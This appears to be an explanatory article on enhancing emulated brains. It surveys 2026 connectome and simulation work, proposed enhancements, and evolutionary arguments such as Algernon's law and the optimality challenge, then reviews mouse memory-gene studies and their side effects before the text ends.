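# Enhancing emulated brains: technical routes and the evolutionary argument about side effects

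## What an emulated brain is and which changes have been proposed

An emulated brain is a computer program that reproduces the workings of one particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. The idea is also called whole brain emulation or mind uploading, and older papers call the resulting mind an upload. As of late 2026, nobody has fully emulated the brain of a human or any other animal. People have been asking since the 1990s what such a mind could do, partly because software is much easier to alter than tissue. An enhancement here means a change that raises a mental function above its normal healthy level or adds a new one, whether or not the change is good on balance.

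*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation, following Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for the field. An emulation gets the right outputs by running the same internal causes as the original, at some chosen level of biological detail, while a simulation only matches the outputs. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary, which may write convincingly in the diarist's voice. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely invent something, whereas an emulation would either find the memory or find that there is none. The distinction matters for enhancement because nobody could learn what extra dopamine would do to the diarist by adjusting the diary model, which contains nothing that corresponds to dopamine.

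### Neurons, synapses and what changes them

A neuron is a cell that adds up electrical signals from other cells and, once the sum passes a threshold, sends a brief pulse (a spike) down its fibre. The fibre meets other neurons at junctions called synapses, where a spike usually releases a chemical that makes the receiving cell more or less likely to fire. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and more than 100 trillion synapses. Many of them are in the cortex, the folded outer sheet that does much of perception, planning and reasoning.

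Chemicals called neuromodulators, such as dopamine and noradrenaline, alter how this network behaves by changing how whole populations of neurons respond. Experience also alters the network's behavior by changing its connections. This capacity for change is called plasticity, and lasting memories depend on it. Working memory, by contrast, is the small amount of information that a person can hold in mind and manipulate at once, such as the running total in a sum done without paper.

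### Scanning a brain and learning its rules

Building an emulation involves two separate jobs. One is to scan the structure of an individual brain. Technicians chemically preserve the dead tissue, cut it into sections often tens of nanometres thick, and image each section with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from section to section, while people correct its mistakes, to produce a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses. The procedure destroys the brain, and each person needs a separate scan because brains are wired differently. Zanichelli and colleagues report that even among worms of the same sex and age, as many as 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ from one animal to the next. The amount of data is another obstacle. They estimate that the raw images of a human brain would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte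 is a billion terabytes).

The other job is to learn the rules. Firing rules govern how a neuron turns its inputs into spikes over milliseconds, and update rules govern how neurons and synapses change over minutes to years. The rules probably vary much less between people than wiring does, so researchers might have to work them out only once. But a connectome does not contain them. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, notes that a connectome lacks the strength, delay and current of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron.

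The worm *C. elegans* is the clearest example of the limits of a wiring diagram. Biologists have had its diagram since 1986. In 2023 a team activated the worm's neurons with light and measured how others in the head responded, covering 23,433 pairs of cells. The signals often took routes the anatomy did not predict, because some travel outside the synapses. Davy Deng, an MIT doctoral student who works on the worm, concludes in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that a wiring diagram alone does not contain enough information to simulate a brain. He wants to add the chemistry of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves.

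### Why most current models cannot learn

The best-known fly model, which Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, is simple enough to describe in full. Each simulated neuron sums its inputs while slowly leaking charge, and fires at a threshold. Shiu's group gave every neuron the same threshold, time constant and delay. For the strength of the connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ they used

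$$w_{ij} = c\,A_{ij}$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the number of synapses in the connectome (negative if the connection inhibits) and $c$ is a single constant for the entire brain, which they set by trial and error. When they switched on the neurons that taste sugar, activity spread through the network and drove the circuits for feeding.

Nothing in that equation depends on time, so every synaptic strength $w_{ij}$ stays the same throughout an hour of simulated experience, and the model could not learn that a certain smell predicts sugar. Modeling a fly that learns requires strengths that vary with time, $w_{ij}(t)$, and a rule for how they change depending on the recent spikes on both sides of the synapse, the neuromodulators present and quite possibly many slower molecular processes.

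Modellers leave out how synapses change over time mostly because they lack the data. A connectome maps a dead brain at one moment, so nobody can scan the same brain a week later to see which synapses grew. Recordings from living animals cover longer periods, but Zanichelli and colleagues find that in every species they are at least 100 to 1,000 times shorter than a lifespan. Sensors exist for only a small fraction of the hundreds of neuromodulators. One of the candidate rules for synaptic change strengthens a synapse when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one. Laboratory preparations support this rule under particular patterns of stimulation, but they don't show that it governs synaptic change in a behaving animal over days.

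In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons says that any viable emulation must include changes in wiring due to activity, as well as a wiring diagram, accurate neural activity, some non-neuronal cells and modulatory systems such as hormones. No existing model has all of these.

### Worm, fly, mouse and human in late 2026

The worm C. elegans has about 300 neurons, and its most complete model, BAAIWorm (2024), includes 136 of them. The model steers a simulated body towards a chemical in a realistic zigzag. Connecting brain, body and surroundings in a closed loop is an achievement, but the model covers only one behaviour, and its synapses stay fixed once the modellers have tuned them. The best recordings capture only about half of the worm's neurons at once, for minutes at a time.

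Work on the fly has moved fastest. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain's *A connectomics milestone* announced the publication of a map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, the largest brain map to date. An earlier version had been available since 2025. The map contains 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. The nerve cord carries commands to the muscles, so modellers can now connect a mapped brain to a virtual body through the animal's own wiring.

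Claims about fly models need care, though. Earlier in 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly and showed its connectome model making a virtual body walk. The company had connected the model to the body using deep reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network by trial and error until it earns a reward. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes a control experiment that Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington ran in response. The group attached the *worm's* connectome to a fly body and trained it in a similar way, and it walked too. So walking is weak evidence that the brain in the model is doing what a fly's brain does. Shiu, who now heads engineering at Eon, conceded that the company's model is not a full copy of a fly. Mineault makes the same complaint about the hobby projects that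 followed the September map. The fly that plays a video game, for example, had overtrained on a single track and made little use of its eyes.

Better-founded models exist, but most of the early ones predicted simple functions that recordings had already explained, according to The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*. In May 2026, the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, reported an estimate that full emulations of the fruit fly and the larval zebrafish were three to eight years away.

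The mouse brain has some 70 million neurons, and the largest piece densely reconstructed is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. Schons thinks newer methods could produce a complete map in about five years for $100 million, while researchers cited by the McGovern Institute expect it to take 10 to 15 years. Models already cover more of the brain than the maps do. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* reports that in late 2025 a Japanese and American team used the Fugaku supercomputer to run a model of mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The team built it from databases of cell types and connections, so it represents mouse cortex in general and contains no particular mouse's memories.

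The gap is widest for humans. The largest piece of human brain scanned at the level of synapses is again about a cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the whole, and people had fully checked only 104 of its neurons when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote. Yet in 2024 researchers at Fudan University ran a network of 86 billion simulated neurons. According to Schons, they guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which was far too coarse to show a cell, and cut the synapses to about 600 per neuron, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The network ran at 1/120 of natural speed, so five minutes of brain time took ten hours, and one day of learning would have taken four months.

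A German team has since shown that a network with the cortex's 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections can run on the JUPITER supercomputer. Tangermann, in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, quotes Thomas Nowotny, a professor at the University of Sussex, as saying that even if people can simulate something the size of a brain, "we can't make simulations of the brain". In November 2026 Stanford announced plans for a "digital twin" of the human brain, a model to be trained on five years of data that have not yet been collected. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes open questions about its usefulness and feasibility. A model that learns to match recordings is a simulation, in the sense above, until someone shows that it produces the match by the same mechanisms as the brain.

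Recent work has produced larger brain maps and simulations, but the update rules are still missing. According to the Allen Institute's article, human emulation is a few decades away.

### Four kinds of change

Most proposals for enhancing an emulation trace back to a few works. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap described what building one would require. Carl Shulman wrote in 2010 about what follows from being able to copy, edit and restore a mind. Sotala (2012) surveyed these and other ideas in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, and Bostrom presented a similar list to a much wider readership in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The proposals fall into four kinds: more speed, more tissue, changed parameters and new connections to software.

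Speeding up an emulated brain means running it unchanged on faster hardware, so that it does more thinking per hour. Sotala calculates that even a mind 10% faster gains more than a month of thinking time every year.

More tissue means adding simulated neurons, most obviously to the cortex. Sotala came to something close to this from computing. If a fraction $f$ of a program can run in parallel, then $n$ processors speed it up by a factor of

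$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/n}$$

which is known as Amdahl's law. With 95% of the work in parallel, a thousand processors give a speed-up of just under 20, because the remaining 5% takes as long as ever. Processors that no longer buy speed might still buy breadth, he suggested: more trains of thought at once, something like a larger working memory. In support he cited correlations between brain size and intelligence within rats, within humans and across species. But those brains grew up with their extra tissue, which is rather different from attaching new cortex to an adult.

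Changing parameters alters the values that govern neurons, such as how strongly a cell responds to dopamine or how readily a synapse changes, without altering the number of neurons. Sotala reports Shulman's suggestion that edits to an emulation could mimic the effects of drugs, neurosurgery or genetic engineering, and could remove the neural effects of boredom and fatigue. Sotala warned that an emulation distressed by the deaths of its friends might give itself the delusion that they are still alive, and then have no wish to undo the edit.

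One proposed change is to connect the simulated neurons to software that no brain contains, such as a calculator, a searchable store of memories, or an additional sense. Sotala's survey includes Eliezer Yudkowsky's "codic cortex", a region that would let a mind perceive computer code the way the visual cortex lets people perceive objects. People see a blue cup as blue in both yellow and red light. Similarly, a mind with a codic cortex would see two differently written programs that produce the same sequence of numbers as the same thing, without having to reason it out.

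The four kinds of change overlap. Somebody who wanted a larger working memory could add cortex, adjust dopamine or attach an external store, and the side effects might differ. They also require different scientific knowledge. Running a brain faster requires no more understanding of it than emulating it did, but new cortex is useless until it has learned to work with the existing cortex, so it could not be tested in a model with fixed synapses.

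Shulman proposed looking for side effects by making thousands or even millions of copies of an emulation, altering each one differently, testing them hard over a long period and keeping the changes that work. Sotala accepts that some changes could still cause long-term problems that nobody foresees. A slow fault will appear only in an emulation that learns and ages as a person does, and no such emulation exists yet to copy. For now, the evidence for predicting which changes have hidden side effects has to come from animals, people, models and theory. The theory includes Bostrom and Sandberg's evolutionary optimality challenge, which is to explain, for any supposed improvement, why we have not already evolved to be that way.

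## The argument that evolution has already tuned the brain

Natural selection has worked on the human brain for a very long time. If increasing one simple property, such as the number of neurons or their response to dopamine, made people better off all round, mutations with that effect should have spread long ago. Yudkowsky (1996) applied this reasoning to enhancement before Bostrom and Sandberg did, in *Algernon's Law*, a web essay he revised in 1999. He stated it as a rule: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." People with the enhancement would on balance have left fewer descendants in the conditions in which humans evolved. The name comes from the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, whose surgically raised intelligence does not last.

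### Algernon's law

Yudkowsky argues that the human brain expanded recently, so most of its mental machinery is young in evolutionary terms. He therefore expects few parts to depend on one another so heavily that further change would be difficult. Simple mutations with large benefits would have had ample opportunity to spread. Since they have not made everyone far more intelligent, he concludes that any simple mutation that brings a large gain must also bring a larger loss.

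The law is compatible with small gains, complicated changes, and changes that would have left our ancestors with fewer descendants but that a person today would gladly accept. Yudkowsky called it a tool, not a physical law, and compared it to Murphy's law, which is useful to engineers even though things do not always go wrong.

The essay offers little evidence. Its longest case study is Yudkowsky himself, who inferred from a school test score, his low mental energy and a lot of introspection that an oddity in his brain had strengthened his causal reasoning at the expense of planning. He thought the clearest case was hyperlexia, in which children read far beyond their age but have trouble understanding speech. Such cases show that a strength and a weakness can occur together, but not that one caused the other, and anyone who looks for such pairs will find some.

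His mailing-list post of the following year, *Nootropics and Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1997), is more useful for thinking about emulations. (A nootropic is a drug meant to improve thinking.) It separates the ways in which an enhancement could lower fitness. Very clever people might lose interest in having children, or their neighbours might lynch them. The body might be unable to support the change, because a bigger head does not fit through the birth canal or because faster neurons use too much energy. Or the enhancement might weaken another mental ability, and Yudkowsky took cognitive trade-offs of this kind to be the law's main subject. The distinction matters for emulations because bodily limits such as the size of the birth canal do not apply to software, but an emulation's neurons can still do only so many things at once.

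He illustrated a cognitive cost with a search tree. Suppose that an ability works by exploring possibilities, each of which leads to $b$ more, and that exploring to depth $D$ takes $N = b^D$ neurons. Then

$$D = \frac{\log N}{\log b}$$

and doubling the neurons adds only $\log 2/\log b$ levels. With $b = 2$, a thousand neurons reach a depth of about 10, and two thousand reach 11. With $b = 4$, a million neurons also reach a depth of 10, and taking a second million from some other ability adds half a level. The ability that gave up its neurons has lost everything. Nobody knows whether real mental abilities have returns that diminish this steeply, so the calculation shows how a bad bargain could arise, not that the brain's bargains are this bad.

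Yudkowsky, who invented the law, also listed drugs or procedures that might get round it, including extra neurons, faster neurons and greater plasticity. These are among the main proposals for emulated brains. He therefore exempted much of what people now want to do to emulations, provided someone supplies the extra resources and can explain why evolution had not already supplied them.

Later writers have extended the idea. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, wrote about it in *The Algernon Argument* (2010) and was doubtful about most drugs and supplements sold as aids to thinking. Others apply it to every kind of biological improvement. The web page *What is Algernon's Law?* says that people slide between strict and loose versions, which makes the law frustrating to discuss. Iodised salt is not an exception even to the loose versions, because it corrects a deficiency and restores normal function,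 which is not enhancement in the sense used here. It can look like an exception because, where diets lack iodine, it protects children's intelligence very cheaply, and no mutation could have done the same, since no gene can make a chemical element.

In *Why Aren't We Smarter Already*, the psychologists Hills and Hertwig (2011) attributed the limits of human intelligence to evolutionary trade-offs. They distinguished trade-offs within a task, where performance falls once some quantity passes its best level, from trade-offs between tasks, where doing better at one means doing worse at another. An engineer who tests an altered emulation only on the ability she meant to improve would notice a within-task trade-off but miss a between-task one.

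### The evolutionary optimality challenge

Yudkowsky's rule predicts that an enhancement will have a drawback. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) turned the rule into a question. If an intervention would be an enhancement, they ask, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" A good enough answer counts in favour of going ahead. They accept three kinds of answer, which they call changed tradeoffs, value discordance and evolutionary restrictions.

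Tradeoffs change when people live in conditions that differ from the ones in which humans evolved. Attention is the example most relevant to emulation. Hunter-gatherers who noticed movement at the edge of their vision could avoid predators and enemies, and they had little use for hours of concentration on abstract material. An office worker has roughly the opposite needs. A drug that shifts the balance towards concentration might therefore help now, because being less aware of one's surroundings seldom matters any more. New resources can also change a tradeoff. The brain uses a lot of energy, for example, but this matters less when food is plentiful. Bostrom and Sandberg are more wary of drugs that reduce sleep. Well-fed people have less need to save energy by sleeping, but sleep has other, poorly understood functions that people who slept less might lose.

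Value discordance means that people want things other than descendants. Contraception is a clear example, since it is obvious why humans did not evolve an off-switch for fertility. Compassion is a subtler example. A drug that made people more compassionate would probably have reduced their fitness in the distant past, because they would have spared enemies who later came back, but many people would consider greater compassion good. Bostrom and Sandberg say that anyone who uses value discordance to explain why evolution did not produce an enhancement should be able to identify the fitness-reducing effect and be willing to live with it. If nobody can think of a plausible effect, the real one may be a serious side effect that nobody has noticed.

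Evolutionary restrictions are limits on what mutation and selection can produce. The human appendix can become infected and cause death, so people would probably have been better off without it. But a smaller appendix gets infected more easily. If selection can only shrink the organ gradually, the organ stays, although a surgeon can remove it in one operation.

Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, kept these answers under slightly different names and restated how to act on the result. A good answer removes one reason for pessimism, although any particular intervention can still fail for ordinary reasons. If nobody can explain why the trait is as it is, they advise great caution unless there is other evidence, such as long experience or animal tests. If the most plausible explanation suggests that the change would be harmful, they expect it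 to fail or backfire. If several explanations conflict, one can weigh the odds or investigate further. They do not offer any of this as a substitute for clinical trials.

### Costs near a fitness peak

Behind both the rule and the question is the picture of a peak, with evolution having climbed to the top. How much follows from being at the top depends on the size of the change. Let $x$ be some quantity such as a cell's response to dopamine, $W(x)$ the fitness of people who have that amount of it, and $x^*$ the amount at which fitness is highest. A smooth curve has no slope at its top, so for a small change $d$

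$$W(x^* + d) \approx W(x^*) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,|W''|\,d^2$$

where $W''$ measures how sharply the curve bends at the peak. Because the cost depends on the square of the change, a change one tenth the size costs one hundredth as much. The argument is therefore a good reason to expect trouble from tripling some quantity. It is hardly any reason to expect trouble from raising it by 1%.

Small changes can also be worth having, because what a person values need not peak in the same place as fitness. Suppose that each extra unit of $x$ is worth $k$ to the person over and above its effect on fitness. The change in value is then

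$$kd - \tfrac{1}{2}\,|W''|\,d^2$$

For small $d$ the gain always exceeds the loss. The best change is $d = k/|W''|$, and at twice that distance the loss equals the gain.

Bostrom and Sandberg cite a 2001 review of published studies across many species, which found that the selection holding a trait at its peak is often fairly weak. If peaks in the brain are equally flat, $|W''|$ is small and even moderate changes would do little harm. Selection would also keep each trait only roughly near its peak. But nobody has measured these curves for the settings inside a human brain, and the formula assumes that they are smooth. If a network sits just below the level at which it starts having seizures, a small increase could do great harm.

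An invented example shows why the type of cost matters as well as its size. Say that the benefit of $x$ is $8x - x^2$, that it has a bodily cost of $2x$, and that it has a cognitive cost of another $2x$. The net value is

$$8x - x^2 - 2x - 2x = 4x - x^2$$

which is highest at $x = 2$. Now copy the brain into software, where there is no body to pay the bodily cost. The net value becomes $6x - x^2$, which is highest at $x = 3$.

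| $x$ | Net value with both costs | Net value without the bodily cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 0 | 8 |
| 6 | −12 | 0 |

Most of the improvement comes from removing the burden on the body, which raises the value at $x = 2$ from 4 to 8 without any change to the brain. Increasing $x$ to the new peak at 3 adds only 1 more, and at $x = 4$ the value is back to 8. Someone who reasoned that an emulation could have unlimited $x$ because it has no body might increase $x$ to 6, where the value is 0.

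If the entire cost of $4x$ had been cognitive, the move to software would have removed none of it, and the best value would still be 2. A biologist studying living people would find the same thing either way, that $x$ is about 2 and people on both sides of it do worse. Explaining why evolution stopped there therefore takes separate evidence about how much of the cost is cognitive.

The example also assumes that $8x - x^2$ represents both the benefit to fitness and the benefit to the person. An emulated mathematician might care about proofs far more than their effect on fitness would justify. She could then reasonably prefer a value above 2 even if every cost were cognitive, as long as she knew what she was giving up.

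### Why people differ in intelligence

People differ in intelligence, and part of the difference is genetic. If evolution had already found the best settings, why doesn't everyone have them?

One possible explanation is mutation load, the burden of mildly harmful mutations that selection has not yet removed. New ones appear in every generation. If mutation produces a harmful version of a gene at a rate $u$ per generation, and carrying one copy lowers fitness by a fraction $s$, the harmful version settles at a frequency of roughly

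$$q \approx \frac{u}{s}$$

Severe mutations therefore stay very rare, but mild ones can build up. With $u$ at 1 in 100,000 and $s$ at 0.1%, about 1% of the copies of the gene in the population are faulty. A great many genes affect the brain, so everyone would carry some slight damage, and people with less of it would think better. On this account, their intelligence has no hidden drawback, because it comes from having fewer faults.

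The other explanation is that variants persist because they help in one way and harm in another. The standard example is the sickle-cell gene, which protects against malaria when a person has one copy but causes a potentially fatal anaemia when they have two. Ideally everyone would have exactly one copy, but selection cannot bring that about, because two parents with one copy each have a one in four chance of having a child with two. If the genes behind high intelligence work like this, they also do harm, as Algernon's law would predict.

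Gwern took the second view in reply to a commenter who had raised this objection, and cited the combination of inherited disorders and high average IQ among Ashkenazi Jews. The example is shaky because it relies on a contested hypothesis from 2006 that single copies of the genes for disorders such as Gaucher's disease improve cognition. Bostrom and Sandberg called the evidence for this hypothesis indirect, since it was largely a finding that many people with Gaucher's disease work in occupations associated with high IQ. The 2021 version of their chapter omits the hypothesis.

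The two explanations make different predictions. If mutation load is the main cause, the variants that lower intelligence should mostly be rare, and people who score well on intelligence tests should be healthier on average. If trade-offs are the main cause, the variants should be common, and each should have some benefit. No single common variant accounts for as much as 1% of the variation in IQ, but this fits both explanations, since either could involve many variants with small effects. Both explanations could be partly right.

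Some people reason far better than average and are perfectly healthy, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to improve a brain. A defender of Algernon's law can reply that these people differ from the average in thousands of small genetic ways. Their existence shows that a better brain is possible, which is consistent with the law, but not that anyone could get one by turning up a single setting.

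Even if mutation load were the full explanation, correcting mutations would help an emulation less than an embryo. An emulation copies an adult brain, and correcting a gene would not undo the wiring that grew under its influence. Correction could still help where the gene affects how the adult brain runs. For instance, if a mutation made a channel in the cell membrane slightly slow to open, an engineer could give the simulated channel its normal speed.

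### Lag, local peaks and unreachable designs

Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan objected in 2011 that the optimality challenge wrongly assumes organisms are optimal. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the acceptable answers to the challenge are themselves ways in which evolution falls short. If they have overrated evolution, their test raises too many false alarms, and a proposal that passes it deserves more confidence. That is a fair defence of a screening test, though false alarms do harm if people give up on enhancements that would have worked. The defence works less well for Algernon's law, which is a prediction and can be wrong wherever evolution has left a large, easy gain behind. The law's reliability therefore depends on how often evolution does that, and for what sorts of change.

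Evolution might just be slow. If each copy of a mutation raises fitness by a fraction $s$, the number of generations it takes to spread from a frequency $p_0$ to a frequency $p_1$ is about

$$t \approx \frac{1}{s}\,\ln\frac{p_1(1-p_0)}{p_0(1-p_1)}$$

The logarithm is 9.2 for a rise from 0.01% to 50% of the population. An advantage of 0.1% therefore takes 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, while an advantage of 10% takes 92 generations, or 2,300 years. Bostrom and Sandberg, who give these figures, describe the mutation as recessive, meaning that only people with two copies benefit, but the figures fit a mutation that helps in a single copy. A fully recessive mutation with a 0.1% advantage would need about ten million generations.

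Lag certainly happens. The ability to digest milk as an adult has been spreading for 5,000 to 10,000 years, and only about 35% of adults have it. But lag explains a missing trait best when the benefit is recent, as with milk or reading, or when it is small. Algernon's law is about major enhancements, and large benefits spread quickly. Nor would a simple change in size or strength have to wait for a new mutation, because people already vary and selection can act on that variation at once. Brain size did increase rapidly in the human lineage. Even then, the selection on brain weight was weak, and Bostrom and Sandberg conclude that tradeoffs were limiting it. (Weak selection could also mean that slightly bigger brains were not much use.)

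Humans may also be stuck on a low peak. The formula for the harm done by changes near a peak describes only the peak a species already occupies, and there may be a higher one across a valley that selection cannot cross. Engineers can change many things at once, and Yudkowsky himself expected them to design packages of changes that are harmful one by one but compensate for each other.

One gene often affects several traits at different ages, so evolution cannot easily change one trait without affecting the others. The ε4 version of the APOE gene, for example, makes diarrhoea less common in childhood but raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease in middle age. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people might one day have this version when young and silence it later. Engineers would have even more freedom with an emulation. They could make a receptor more sensitive in one brain region for one hour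 and leave it unchanged everywhere else. Such a change might take a line of code, but evolution could not easily have produced it, so its absence in humans is only weak evidence that it would do harm.

However, being able to change many things at once does not show which combinations would help, and most large combinations of changes to a working brain will make it worse. Raising one quantity throughout the brain does not get past a local peak in performance unless the curve of performance against that quantity has a second, higher peak further along. Without such a peak, the argument that evolution has already tuned the brain still applies.

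Evolution could not have produced some designs. No cell can build a silicon chip, for example, so the absence of chips from brains is no evidence that they would be useless there. Bostrom and Sandberg warn against using this answer too freely, because it holds only if evolution had no way of getting the same effect, by the engineer's method or any other. Some proposals for emulations clearly meet this condition, since no mutation could have made neurons run a thousand times faster or connected them to a searchable database. The answer is harder to apply to an engineer who doubles the cells' response to dopamine by editing one number. Mutations can alter how many receptors a cell makes, so evolution could have produced much the same change, and the proposal still needs an explanation of why that change did not persist.

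### Hanson's argument from opacity

The economist Robin Hanson reaches a similar conclusion by a different route in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a society of emulated people. He argues that minds are hard to improve because they are opaque and tangled. An engineer cannot easily tell what a piece of the network does, and changing it affects many other pieces. Programmers have the same problem with old, undocumented software.

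Algernon's law is about whether better settings for the brain exist, while Hanson's argument is about whether anyone could find them. People often confuse the two. Bostrom and Sandberg's chapter opens with how complex and poorly understood the brain is, which concerns the difficulty of finding improvements, before it gets to evolution. Either problem could occur without the other, since a brain might have a large improvement available that nobody can find, or engineers might understand a brain perfectly and discover that its settings can't be improved.

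Shulman's proposal to alter thousands of copies and keep the ones that do better would help to tell these situations apart. Trial and error could work even if engineers didn't understand the brain, at least for effects that show up during the test. Near a true peak, though, it would find only changes that made the brain worse, however many copies the engineers tried. Escaping a bodily constraint, by contrast, moves the peak, as in the example above, but does not make the brain any easier to understand.

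The two arguments also partly conflict. Yudkowsky's reasoning requires the brain's newer mechanisms to be fairly independent of one another, because mutations too would be unlikely to improve a badly tangled brain. If the brain is as tangled as Hanson argues, evolution may have missed large improvements, but engineers will find them hard to achieve for the same reason. If its parts are instead separate enough for selection to have tuned them one by one, engineers should eventually be able to understand them, but will probably find that the simple settings are already good.

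## Measured costs of single cognitive boosts in animals and humans

If Algernon's law holds, any simple change that improves a healthy brain should make something else worse. Biologists have made dozens of such changes in animals, and a few have turned up in people. The biologists have found real side effects, but not consistently, and which ones they found depended a good deal on what they were trained to look for.

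### Mice with extra NR2B

The best-known case is a mouse that Ya-Ping Tang, Joe Tsien and colleagues engineered in 1999. They altered the NMDA receptor, a channel that opens only when the sending neuron releases glutamate while the receiving neuron is already active. Calcium then flows in and starts the process that strengthens the synapse. Most NMDA receptors in the forebrain contain an NR2A or NR2B subunit. *Plasticity of NMDA receptor NR2B subunit in memory and chronic pain* (Zhuo, 2009) reports that current through receptors with NR2B fades three to four times more slowly than current through those with NR2A, which lets in more calcium. Animals normally make less NR2B as adults than when young, but Tang's team gave mice extra copies of the gene, which kept production in the forebrain high.

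*Both Genetic and Environmental Changes Can Enhance Learning and Memory* (Flinn, 2016) reports that the engineered mice still recognised an object three days after seeing it and spent their time sniffing a new one, while normal mice had forgotten it. The engineered mice also froze more than normal mice when returned to a cage where they had been shocked an hour, a day and ten days earlier. They stopped freezing sooner once repeated visits brought no shock, so their stronger memories were not harder to revise. In a pool with a hidden platform, the engineered mice were faster in the third and fourth sessions, but the normal mice then caught up.

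Two years later, Wei, Wang and colleagues reported a side effect in *Genetic enhancement of inflammatory pain by forebrain NR2B overexpression* (2001). The mice had extra NR2B in the anterior cingulate and insular cortex, two parts of the forebrain that process pain. They reacted normally to brief pain but more strongly to injections that inflame tissue. *Investigation of Molecular Mechanism of Chronic Pain in the Anterior Cingulate Cortex* adds that they were unusually sensitive to touch one and three days after such an injection. Zhuo reports the same heightened response in a second line of NR2B mice, so it is unlikely to have resulted from where the new gene was inserted in the first line. Inflammation also raises NR2B in the cingulate cortex of normal mice, and drugs that block NR2B there make them less sensitive.

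The cause is in the cortex, so this counts as a cognitive side effect, and an emulation with the same change would have it too. But the emulation would suffer only if it received the signals that inflamed tissue sends. An engineer could also raise NR2B only outside the cingulate cortex. That might lose some of the benefit, though, because according to Zhuo, blocking NR2B in the cingulate also weakens fear memories.

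Min Zhuo worked on both the memory experiments and the pain experiments. Most researchers who engineer mice with better memory don't work with anyone who studies pain.

Tsien's group also tested for one other possible cost, brain damage in old age. Animals make less NR2B from puberty onwards, and one hypothesis was that this protects their neurons from being poisoned by years of extra calcium. Boston University's *Mighty Mice Stay Smarter Longer* describes five memory tests on mice aged about 15 to 18 months, which is old for a mouse. The engineered mice still did better than normal ones. This result removes that explanation for why NR2B evolved to decline, but doesn't provide another.

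The size of the gain is uncertain because it depended partly on how the mice were housed. In 2001 Tang's team put some adult mice in a large box with toys, tunnels and a wheel for three hours a day. After two weeks, Flinn reports, the normal mice had 250% more NR2B and did as well on the fear tests as the engineered mice. On object recognition they matched engineered mice from plain cages, though engineered mice that had also had the toys did better still. Part of the gene's effect was therefore to make up for a dull cage, which is closer to correcting a deficiency, as iodised salt does, than to enhancement. People whose brains are scanned have presumably had more stimulation than laboratory mice, so a similar change might help them less.

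Cui, Jin and colleagues (2011), in *Forebrain NR2B Overexpression Facilitating the Prefrontal Cortex Long-Term Potentiation*, also found better working memory in NR2B mice, and Wang, Cui and colleagues (2009), in *Genetic Enhancement of Memory and Long-Term Potentiation but Not CA1 Long-Term Depression*, reproduced the memory gain in rats. Tsien co-authored both papers, so neither is an independent replication. Drug studies support the finding less clearly. Zhuo cites one in which a drug that blocked NR2B had no effect on how well rats learned the pool task, which is odd if NR2B controls this kind of learning.

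Slightly different versions of the change do harm. Synapses need to weaken as well as strengthen. *Molecular and Genetic Determinants of the NMDA Receptor for Superior Learning* describes mice with a hybrid of the NR2B and NR2A subunits, whose synapses strengthened more than usual but had trouble weakening. These mice had worse memory than normal. Someone judging edits to an emulation by how strongly its synapses responded would have approved this change as well as the one that improved memory.

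### The other clever mice

Altering NR2B is one of many genetic changes that improve memory in mice. *Genes and signaling pathways involved in memory enhancement in mutant mice* (Lee, 2014) lists 47 such changes. Some strengthen signals between neurons, some weaken inhibition, and others affect how cells make proteins after an experience. Most genetic changes to the mouse brain make memory worse, so these are the successes from a much larger set of attempts. Still, 47 is more than one would expect if evolution had left few simple improvements.

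Lee names side effects for four of these boosts: pain in NR2B mice and reduced flexibility in the other three. Mice with extra AC1, an enzyme that relays calcium signals inside the cell, recognised objects better but took longer to unlearn a fear. Inhibiting calcineurin, another enzyme, also strengthened memories and made them harder to unlearn. Mice without the protein FKBP12 remembered a frightening place better than normal mice, but they struggled to learn the new position of a hidden platform in a pool after experimenters moved it. They also preferred familiar objects to new ones and buried marbles repeatedly.

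Lee's main table lists two more drawbacks without comment. Mice that lacked the enzyme GCN2 and mice with extra EC-SOD, another enzyme, did better in the pool but were worse at remembering where they had received a shock. In total, six of the 47 changes had a reported drawback.

Several of the mice with stronger memories were also better at revising what they had learned. NR2B mice and mice without a protein called PKR unlearned fear faster than normal. Mice that lost the enzyme Cdk5 as adults were better both at remembering a frightening place and at relearning the platform's position. Lee says nobody knows why some of these changes do harm and others apparently do not. He suspects that many side effects arise because the change affects the whole forebrain or body when only one region needed it.

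Weakening inhibition has a more obvious risk, since inhibition prevents excessive brain activity. In *Genetic inhibition of glutamate allosteric potentiation of GABAARs in mice*, researchers altered a receptor for GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter, so that glutamate no longer boosted its response. The mice became slightly better at recognising objects (average score 0.64 against 0.56) and made fewer errors finding their way out of a maze. Their brains were also overexcitable, and they behaved abnormally in other ways.

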